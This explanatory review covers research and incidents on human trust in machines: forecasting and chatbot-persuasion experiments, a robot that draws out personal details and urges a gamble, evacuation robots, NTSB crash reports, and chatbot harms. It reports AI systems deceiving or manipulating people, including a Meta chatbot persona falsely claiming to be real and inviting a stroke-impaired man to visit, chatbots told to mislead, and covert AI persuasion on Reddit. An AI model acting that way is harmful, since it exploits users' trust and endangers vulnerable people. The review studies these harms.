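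Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than the humans in every study. Of those who had seen both the model's and a human's forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better. In the airline task, the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's results lowered participants' confidence in it. Seeing a human's results lowered their confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

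The model's forecasts for students were off by an average of about 23 percentile points, which may have disappointed people who expected a machine to be nearly perfect. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of an algorithm and lower them when they see it fail.

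Dietvorst and colleagues also made participants use either all of the model's forecasts or none. Their 2018 paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Chatbot users can nearly always edit or reject part of an answer, so a visible error may be less likely to make them stop using the chatbot.

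#### Errors made with confidence

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, examined errors in a question-answering system that displayed a confidence level. In their experiments, 297 people each saw 60 answers from a simulated system to questions invented so that nobody could know or look up the answers. For each answer, participants decided whether the system was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the result.

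In the control group, the system answered correctly about 70% of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right. Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the 11th to 15th were all wrong and stated with high confidence. This group then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the control group. Their bets were still lower more than 25 questions after the errors. They also earned less, about 4.0 cents per question compared with 5.2. A single confident error had no detectable effect on betting.

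Correct answers stated with low confidence lowered people's bets less than confident errors did. The bets measure how well people thought they could tell when the system was right. They don't directly measure trust in its answers, because someone who was sure an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. The system's stated confidence was almost the only clue to whether it was right, and participants seem to have learned that this clue could mislead them. Their caution cost them money because the system became dependable again, which they had no way of knowing.

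### Trust carried from one subject to another

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether errors on one subject affect trust on another. They gave 62 people a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and made the system confidently wrong on only one subject. Bets on that subject fell by about 0.9 cents, and bets on the other by about 0.5 cents. People distinguished somewhat between the subjects, but more than half of the loss carried over.

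This partial carry-over of distrust can be reasonable, since a fault in how a system states its confidence may affect every subject. It can also make people reject good answers. In the smart-home experiment, a loss of trust spread between components that shared a voice, and a chatbot similarly appears to be one adviser on every subject. The experiment tested only whether distrust carries over, not whether a good record on trivia would make people trust the system more on mathematics.

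### Whether a good record makes a chatbot more persuasive

The experiments on political persuasion used chatbots with no track record, and the forecasting and betting experiments used machines that didn't argue. Jones and colleagues combined track records with persuasion by randomly giving a chatbot a good or bad record before it tried to change someone's mind.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows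 how many switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | People | Learned the right answers? | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had been right half the time | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one they were unsure about | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one they were unsure about | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one they had confidently got right | 106 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
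| 3: one they had confidently got right | 97 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: one they were confident about, rightly or wrongly | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

A chatbot with a good record was much more persuasive than one with a bad record when people received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused the record to matter, because the researchers randomly decided who received it.

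The results do not clearly show that an accurate record makes a chatbot more persuasive than having no record. In the fourth experiment, the chatbot changed people's minds in 83% of first conversations where they disagreed, and in 90% of final conversations after a perfect record, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, but it was flawed because the chatbot argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. A fairer comparison, made afterwards, found a rise from 74% to 90%, but the evidence was weaker when the researchers used a larger set of first conversations. People trusted the chatbot so much at the start that there was little room for improvement.

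The third experiment also suggests that a confirmed good record can increase persuasion. The chatbot was equally accurate in the first four conversations of both "always right" groups, but it persuaded 67% of the people who had received feedback and 38% of those who hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, a rough confidence interval for the difference is 10 to 48 percentage points. The people it persuaded in the feedback group gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of. Feedback had also shown people in this group that two of their own confident answers were wrong, so some of them may have followed the chatbot because they trusted themselves less.

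#### What feedback corrects

Feedback reduced overtrust but didn't always remove it. In the first experiment, 61% of people followed a chatbot's advice after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. That is more than the 40% or so who might have switched by chance because they were unsure of their own answers. Yet the same group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

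People sometimes resisted false claims even without feedback. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-wrong chatbot won 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. But by the fifth conversation, the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

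This kind of resistance depends on what people already know. Across all four experiments, the chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it, by about 17 points if people were 90% confident in their original answer but only about one point if they were 50% confident. Confidence is also an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

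Even with feedback, participants could not tell why the chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose chatbot was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had told the chatbot to mislead them. People can therefore learn from an adviser's errors that its advice is bad without learning whether it is incompetent or hostile.

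#### Why the record mattered

People may not need a conversation to learn from a chatbot's record. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the chatbot's answer. Among those who got feedback, 25% followed the final hint if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, but they did not clearly increase the effect of the record, so people may just have learned how often the source was right.

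That explanation fits less well with the fourth experiment, in which a good record helped the chatbot but not human advisers. People followed 51% of human advisers with a perfect record and 45% of those who had been right half the time. The human advisers had to defend answers the researchers assigned, and some gave bad explanations for right answers. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Such explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

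These experiments lasted one session, and participants weren't paid for correct answers. All five conversations were about similar kinds of questions. The experiments therefore don't show whether a year of good recipes from a chatbot would make its advice about a pension more persuasive.

### Weeks and months of use

Longer studies provide better evidence of how trust develops than of whether a chatbot's record causes it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr's team in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's consistency and transparency as well as its performance. In the team's experiments with repeated legal decisions, trust depended partly on how accurate the AI system was and when its errors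 occurred.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and suggests that they may have drifted towards relying too much on AI for complex technical tasks. Their concern about data safety also fell, from 5.9 to 4.9 on a ten-point scale. But the AI systems may also have changed between surveys, and growing reliance is overtrust only if it grows faster than the systems improve.

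Differences between heavy and light users are also hard to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

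## Experiments in which a trusted machine misleads people

In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail its users at a chosen moment, which they can rarely do when studying ordinary use. Several experiments have given people a good or bad experience with a robot and then had it encourage a risky bet or point the way during a fire alarm.

### A treasure hunt with a robot

In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot could use social engineering, which is manipulating people into revealing information or doing something that may harm them. They followed the hacker Kevin Mitnick's model, in which an attacker learns about a target, builds trust and then exploits that trust.

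Aroyo's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Each of 61 Italian adults was alone in a room with iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike face. They had 20 minutes to find five hidden plastic eggs and would win €7.50 if they found them all. The experimenter introduced the robot and its abilities but did not say what part it would play in the game.

#### Personal questions

The robot began with three to five minutes of small talk. Between jokes, it asked about people's jobs, birthdays, families and pets. Many of the questions came from research on the security questions that banks and websites use to confirm a customer's identity.

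Of the 61 participants, 92% answered every question. They rated the questions as unintrusive and said they had answered honestly. Five felt more open with the robot than they would with a person, because a machine could not judge them or have a hidden motive.

The robot's reliability cannot explain these answers, because the robot had not yet helped anyone. People may have trusted the research institute instead, since they had signed a consent form under which their data would stay confidential. They might have told less to a robot that asked the same questions in a shopping centre.

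#### Correct hints

Once the hunt started, participants could touch the robot's chest to ask for help. For each egg, the robot first pointed to an area and then offered up to three spoken clues, the last as plain as "under the chair". Every hint was correct. People nearly always searched where the robot pointed.

Those who still failed to find the egg there could ask for another hint or search somewhere else on their own. The table shows how often they asked for another hint.

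| Egg | People who never found all five | People who found all five, then gambled and lost | People who found all five, then gambled and won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 71% | 50% |
| Second | 69% | 76% | 80% |
| Third | 87% | 95% | 100% |
| Fourth | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Fifth | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Correct hints may have caused this increase by building trust, but the eggs also became harder to find and time was running out, so people needed more help whether or not they trusted the robot more. Some participants said they had avoided asking early on because they wanted to win by themselves, not because they doubted the robot. The 100% at the bottom of the first column means little because only one of the 24 people in that group reached the fifth egg.

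#### The gamble

The 37 people who found all five eggs expected the game to end there. Instead, the robot told them about a sixth. If they found it, they would win €15, but if they failed, they would lose the €7.50 they had just won. They would have three minutes plus any time they had left. The robot said they could knock on the door to stop, but that it thought they should give it a try.

All 37 gambled, including 16 people with the highest scores on a questionnaire about avoiding risk, and 21 lost. Most people decided quickly. On average, they touched the robot to accept about a second before it finished speaking, since they could read its words on a screen. Asked later whether the robot had influenced their decision, 62% said yes, 24% said no, and the rest said "in some way" or did not know. The researchers paid everyone €15 in the end.

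### Whether the correct hints caused the gambling

The treasure hunt follows the pattern in Sobel's theory, in which an adviser gives accurate information until the adviser's reputation is worth exploiting. The experiment cannot show that the robot's record made people gamble, because every participant had the same reliable robot. It also had no group that received the offer from a screen, without a recommendation, so perhaps everyone would have gambled anyway.

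Participants had other good reasons to accept the offer. The stake was only €7.50, and some said they were excited to go on playing. The offer was also close to a fair bet. Someone with an even chance of finding the sixth egg would win €7.50 on average by gambling, the same as by stopping. In fact, 43% found it, so gambling was worth about €6.50 on average, €1 less than stopping. But with only 37 people, the true chance of success could easily have been above one-half, and people who had just found five eggs out of five had some reason to expect that it was.

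The robot therefore encouraged a risk but did not give false advice. Participants' own reports are also hard to interpret. Someone who says the robot influenced them may mean that they trusted its judgement, or only that they would not have thought of gambling without its offer.

The 21 people who lost the bet found the robot more likeable after the experiment than before it, and they trusted its ability more. Aroyo suggests that they felt sympathy for it, as if a child had lost a game alongside them. On average, participants guessed that the robot was about 12 years old. Another possible reason is that people blamed themselves for not finding the egg. The ratings reflect the whole session, including the correct hints, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss.

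#### A robot that breaks down

In *Expectations Vs. Reality*, Aroyo, Pasquali and colleagues (2021) repeated the game with 68 people and a robot that appeared to malfunction. Its voice became distorted as it wished them good luck. Later, it stopped twice while pointing and garbled one of its spoken hints. Finally, it made a loud electrical noise, slumped forward and restarted. The researchers had chosen these faults because people in an online test considered them the most severe.

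The analysis covered 63 people and left out five for whom the robot had not carried out all four planned failures. Only 15 of the 63 found all five eggs, and all 15 then gambled. Questionnaires showed no clear loss of trust compared with the original experiment.

The follow-up therefore rules out the explanation that people gambled because the robot seemed to work flawlessly. It does not rule out the more plausible explanation that they gambled because its hints were correct, since the right clue appeared on the screen even when the robot's speech was garbled. A person can reasonably distrust a robot's loudspeaker and still trust its hints about where the eggs are. Aroyo and colleagues report that some participants thought faults were normal in robots and unimportant as long as this one kept working.

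Many people also missed some of the faults, so those faults could not affect their trust. The researchers had tried to make the faults obvious, but only 22 of the 63 people noticed all four, perhaps because they were busy looking for eggs.

The comparison with the original experiment is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a working or a faulty robot. The new participants were seven years older on average, and they were slower from the start, when the robot's only fault had been a distorted "good luck". Several said the prize was far less than they earned in an hour. The result of 15 out of 15 is also compatible with a true gambling rate as low as 78%.

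The follow-up randomised one comparison, which was whether the robot explained its faults. For about half of the participants, it gave a brief explanation after each fault, such as "I have some trouble moving". These participants asked for about 10 hints on average, compared with 12 in the other group. They also tended to rate the robot's information lower, although both groups received the same hints. The explanations made no detectable difference to trust or gambling. Explaining a fault may therefore make people use a robot a little less without making them more careful about a risk it recommends.

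A test of whether accuracy matters would give some people correct hints and others wrong ones before the robot offered the gamble. Jones and colleagues did something similar with a chatbot and found that its record affected how persuasive it was when people learned which answers were right. Players in the treasure hunt got that kind of feedback whenever they looked where the robot pointed, so the hints probably had some effect, but the experiment did not measure its size.

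### Following a robot out of a smoky building

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, let 26 people see a robot work either well or badly and then staged a fire alarm.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. The volunteers then closed the conference room door and read a magazine article, without knowing what the study was about. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

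When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing with its white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead leave the way they had come in, through a doorway with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it.

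#### More obvious failures

The researchers also tried more obvious failures in small exploratory groups, which brought the total to 42 people. Some saw the robot stop moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of them did not leave the way they had come in, although people began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

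Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. A later paper, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not. That makes 40 people, one more than in Robinette's account.

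#### Later evacuations

Other people have also followed a robot in such an emergency. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes a similar procedure, in which the robot first guided people to their task and the alarm went off four minutes after they sat down. Nothing gave them a reason to doubt the robot. Experiments like these confirm that people readily follow a robot, but they do not show that people ignore its past mistakes.

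### The same kind of failure on a computer screen

The people in the smoky building behaved very differently from those in the team's virtual experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), online participants used arrow keys to find the exit of an office-like maze. They chose whether to have a robot guide them before the first maze, and chose again before the second.

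A good robot went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. A poor one either wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. In one version of the experiment, people earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they got out in time. The table covers people who had used the robot in the first round, 90 in each version.

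| Version and first-round guidance | Chose the robot again | Said they trusted it in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, good guidance | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, poor guidance | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, good guidance | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, poor guidance | About 50% | Just over a third |

Poor guidance reduced the share of people who trusted the robot by 53 percentage points in both versions. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped made no detectable difference. But the loss of trust affected people's choices much more in the imagined emergency. When only a bonus was at stake, the difference in robot use after good and poor guidance could have been due to chance.

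The participants' comments help explain why their use of the robot did not always match their trust in it. Some kept using a robot that had failed because they were curious, thought it would do better next time or considered a poor guide better than none. In a pilot test, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was. The fact that people keep using a failing machine is therefore weak evidence that they trust it.

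Before the first round, 85% of people chose the robot in the bonus version, but only 70% did in the emergency version. Many who declined it in the emergency version wrote that they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. The imagined danger seems to have made people more cautious, but the two versions were separate experiments, so their participants may have differed in other ways.

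Wagner and colleagues also describe a virtual experiment much closer to the real fire alarm. A robot got lost on the way to a meeting room in an office building, then offered to lead the person out during an emergency. People trusted and followed this robot much less than one that had taken a direct route. The shape of the maze therefore cannot explain why virtual and real evacuees behaved so differently.

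Chance does not easily explain the difference either. If people in the real building had abandoned a poor guide as often as people in the virtual emergency did, the probability that all 13 who had seen it fail would still follow it would be about 1 in 8,000.

### Why people followed the robot in the real building

#### Urgency and presence

According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. People may also focus on the most obvious way out, which in this case was the one the robot pointed to.

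Time pressure alone is not enough, because half of the virtual evacuees rejected a poor guide even with a clock counting down on the screen. Real smoke and a real alarm may cause a kind of stress that a countdown does not. If so, people could be worst at using what they know about a machine during real emergencies, when they most need that knowledge.

The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge's team in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video from another room. Aroyo describes an experiment by Salem's team in which people carried out odd requests from a robot in the room, such as throwing away letters and using someone else's computer, even after it had made errors. Neither experiment involved an emergency, so people can ignore a robot's errors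 without being under stress.

#### Belief that the fire was staged

Several volunteers explained away the danger as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who suspects a drill has little to lose by following a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and may assume that the researchers want them to. The people who obeyed improper requests from an android may have thought similarly.

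There is some evidence against this explanation, since people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency seemed realistic. But they gave those answers afterwards, and someone who has just fled from harmless smoke may prefer to say they had guessed the emergency was fake. Ethical rules prevent researchers from settling the matter by putting people in real danger.

#### Not noticing another way out

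In the virtual experiments, a screen asked people whether they wanted to use the robot, but nobody asked the volunteers in the real building. Many of them looked almost entirely at the robot and did not notice the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues define trust as accepting a risk when one could do otherwise. They doubt that the experiment in the real building measured trust, because the volunteers may not have realised that they had a choice.

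When the researchers asked people whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it meant they had. The researchers suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. If so, their answers are not independent evidence of trust. Whether people followed the robot out of trust matters less for safety than for theory, because a person who follows a robot into a dead end is in as much danger if they missed the sign as if they saw it and trusted the robot more.

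#### A reasonable decision

Following the robot may also have been sensible. The smoke was in the hallway people had entered through, so an exit at the back could have been safer, and a robot designed for emergencies might have known where the fire was. People tend to leave a building the way they came in, even when another exit is nearby, and a robot that could overcome this habit would save lives in some fires.

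The earlier mistake also did the volunteers little harm. In the maze, people with a poor guide lost their bonus or their imaginary life, whereas in the real building the robot only took the volunteers on a short detour. In Jieun Lee's simulated dairy, too, faults that put nobody in danger had little effect on trust. The volunteers might have reacted differently if the robot had led them the wrong way in an earlier fire drill.

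The main experiment is therefore better evidence that people disregarded a robot's past errors than that they followed advice they should have known was wrong. Sending people toward the dark room was more clearly bad advice, and most people in that group still failed to take the safe way out. However, the group was very small, and there was no comparison group in which an ordinary sign, rather than a robot, pointed to the dark room.

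#### Experience and training

Most of the original volunteers were students who had just met the robot and had to consider an unfamiliar exit. People who work in a building every day, or who have trained as fire wardens, would know more about the other ways out and might be harder to mislead. But experience alone may not be enough, because complacency affects experts too. An experienced warden with dozens of people to get out might also have little time to question a robot's directions.

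### When someone else controls the robot

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the robot and meant no harm. Security researchers worry about robots that an outsider has taken over. Aroyo cites demonstrations and reported cases involving connected toys, household robots and surgical robots.

Someone who takes control of a robot can exploit its owner's existing trust, because the owner does not know that anything has changed. One participant in the treasure hunt said that the robot behaved ethically because someone ethical had programmed it. That is a reasonable judgement about the robot's purpose, but it stops being reliable when a different person gains control. A long record of correct reminders does not help the owner detect the change, because the robot gave those reminders before it was compromised.

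An attacker may not need a robot with a record of reliability. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and people who were alone did so about 80% of the time when it appeared to be delivering food. Of the 15 participants who identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, 13 still let it in.

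The dormitory result suggests that being aware of a danger may not be enough to change what people do. Those who suspected a bomb may have thought it too unlikely to justify being unhelpful, or may have felt awkward about refusing. A rule that nobody lets a delivery robot in without checking with the front desk would spare them that decision.

Aroyo recommends that developers build in security from the start and that the public learn about the risks, in the way many people learned to recognise fraudulent emails. The treasure hunt suggests that education may be harder with robots, because even people whom a questionnaire rated as less vulnerable to social engineering answered the robot's personal questions. Fraudulent emails often come from strangers and ask for something unusual, whereas a compromised household robot would speak in a familiar voice, and its questions about a birthday or a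 pet might sound like ordinary conversation.

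## Accident investigations and evidence from deployed systems

In the treasure hunt and the staged fire alarm, researchers decided what the machine would do and made sure nobody got hurt. Accidents show how people rely on machines when the danger is real. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, has examined two accidents in which people stopped checking an automated system properly.

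### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose antenna cable. Without the antenna, the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading but misses drift caused by wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the switch and went on steering by the estimates.

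| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:00 | The ship left Bermuda for Boston. |
| 12:52 | The receiver first lost the satellite signal. By 13:12 it had lost it for the rest of the voyage. |
| 10 June, about 18:45 | The chief officer saw a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. |
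| About 21:45 | The captain asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. He said yes, although he had not. |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead, a sign of shallows. |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground. |

The ship drifted off course by only about half a nautical mile per hour, so there was no sudden error like the pump faults in the simulated dairy. Most of the officers' checks relied on the same faulty data. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart using coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map however far the ship had drifted.

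An alarm for bad position data had the same weakness. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver lost the satellite signal, both estimates came from the same speed and heading readings, so they always matched.

The ship also had a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems, because regular comparisons should have revealed the error.

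#### What the record contributed

The GPS receiver had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB concluded that the officers "may have believed" they therefore did not need to use two independent sources. The wording is cautious because investigators can more easily establish what people failed to check than why they failed to check it.

The second officer had joined the company less than six weeks before the accident, so he had seen little of this record himself. He had learned the system by reading manuals, watching other officers and using the equipment under their supervision. He may have picked up his colleagues' confidence without their experience. A formula that counts only the successes and failures a person has seen would leave out confidence picked up from others.

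The crew had also seen earlier GPS failures set off the position alarm, so they probably took its silence to mean that the receiver was working. The NTSB calls relying on a backup warning instead of the main indicator "primary/backup inversion." The main indicator was a pair of abbreviations on the receiver's small screen, which showed that the receiver had lost the satellites. The officers had seen these abbreviations many times during brief interruptions and may have learned to ignore them.

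Overreliance was only one of the causes. The receiver was in a room behind the main console and gave a warning that lasted one second. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The companies that made the receiver and the autopilot had made different assumptions about how the receiver would signal bad data. The cruise line had not trained its officers adequately, and international standards for training and equipment were weak.

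Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, its setting for harbours. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, so they could have avoided the accident even if they trusted GPS just as much. Without that warning, the second officer could still have avoided it by acting on the lookouts' reports.

### The fatal test-vehicle crash in Tempe

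On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself, but an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

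| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected the pedestrian, but the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, the system disregarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. |
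| 1.2 | The system identified an imminent collision, but its design held back braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. |
| About 1 | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the system began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer away. |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

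#### Complacency and the limits of a good record

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited earlier research, including the flight-simulator experiment in which people using a consistent system missed more of its failures. That research makes the explanation plausible, but the investigation did not measure how her trust or attention changed over the 73 trips, and some people watch videos even while driving ordinary cars.

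Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently respond to a warning even though she was not watching the road properly. The Royal Majesty's officers had also waited for an alarm. In the Tempe crash, the alert came far too late for anyone to act on it.

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. That distance is too short to show much about the risk of a fatal crash, because deaths on American roads occur only a little more than once per 100 million miles. A car ten times as deadly as average would still have about a 94% chance of covering 560,000 miles without killing anyone. The cars also had human operators, so the record was even weaker evidence that a car could drive safely without one.

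The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but it also found serious faults at Uber. The company had not programmed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

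About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, which could have revealed phone use. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber later restored the second operator and installed cameras that send an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. These changes make a lapse of attention easier to detect and less likely to kill someone, without depending on persuading operators to trust the car less.

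### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

The ship's autopilot and the test car acted on the world as well as giving people information. In March 2025, a chatbot's words alone gave Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, a reason to travel. He set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that in romantic chats, the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment and provided an address.

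The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* reports that Wongbandue had cognitive difficulties after a stroke almost a decade earlier and had recently got lost near his home. His daughter pleaded with him not to go. He left in the dark to catch a train, fell in a car park and injured his head and neck. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he died three days later.

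The invitation and address are strong evidence that the chatbot influenced Wongbandue's decision to travel, but weaker evidence that it caused his fall, which could have happened on another journey. The chatbot could also have influenced him without first earning his trust through a good record. He seems to have been mistaken about what he was talking to, so counting its correct answers would not have protected him.

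Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real people. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of the retiree's death. It said the persona was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity involved in an earlier version, and did not claim to be her. Meta did not address the chatbot's claim to be a real woman.

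An average effect from a persuasion experiment would reveal little about this danger. If a false claim to be human has no effect on 9,999 people but leads one confused person to make a dangerous journey, the average barely changes. People with serious cognitive difficulties may also be less likely to join an online study.

### A lawsuit over a teenager's death

Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) reports at least ten known lawsuits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The cases involved ten users, seven of whom had died by suicide.

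One of the best-known cases concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide, helped with a farewell note, and failed to activate its safeguards over months of conversations. OpenAI disputes parts of their account, according to RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits* (2026), but has acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

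In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* still listed the suit among those OpenAI was facing, so the family's claims about the chatbot's responsibility remain allegations rather than court findings.

Investigators can learn what ChatGPT wrote from chat records, which is more than they usually know about a private conversation, but the records can't directly show what would have happened without those messages. Someone already in distress may talk to a chatbot more, so a long and troubling conversation could partly reflect that distress and partly cause further harm.

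OpenAI's acknowledgement matters whatever the outcome of the case, because a person may trust a chatbot more the longer they talk to it, while its safeguards become less dependable. The person could then come to overtrust the chatbot even if they judged the early part of the conversation correctly.

### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Evidence from lawsuits comes from conversations that preceded a harm. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead tested covert persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment, using Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds can award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them.

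Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. They randomly assigned posts to different kinds of reply. One kind was generic. Another was personalised using an AI model's guesses about the poster's age, sex, politics and other characteristics, based on their earlier posts. A third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

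The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that personalised replies earned deltas about 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies in the forum's style 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The AI therefore appeared to be three to six times as persuasive as people.

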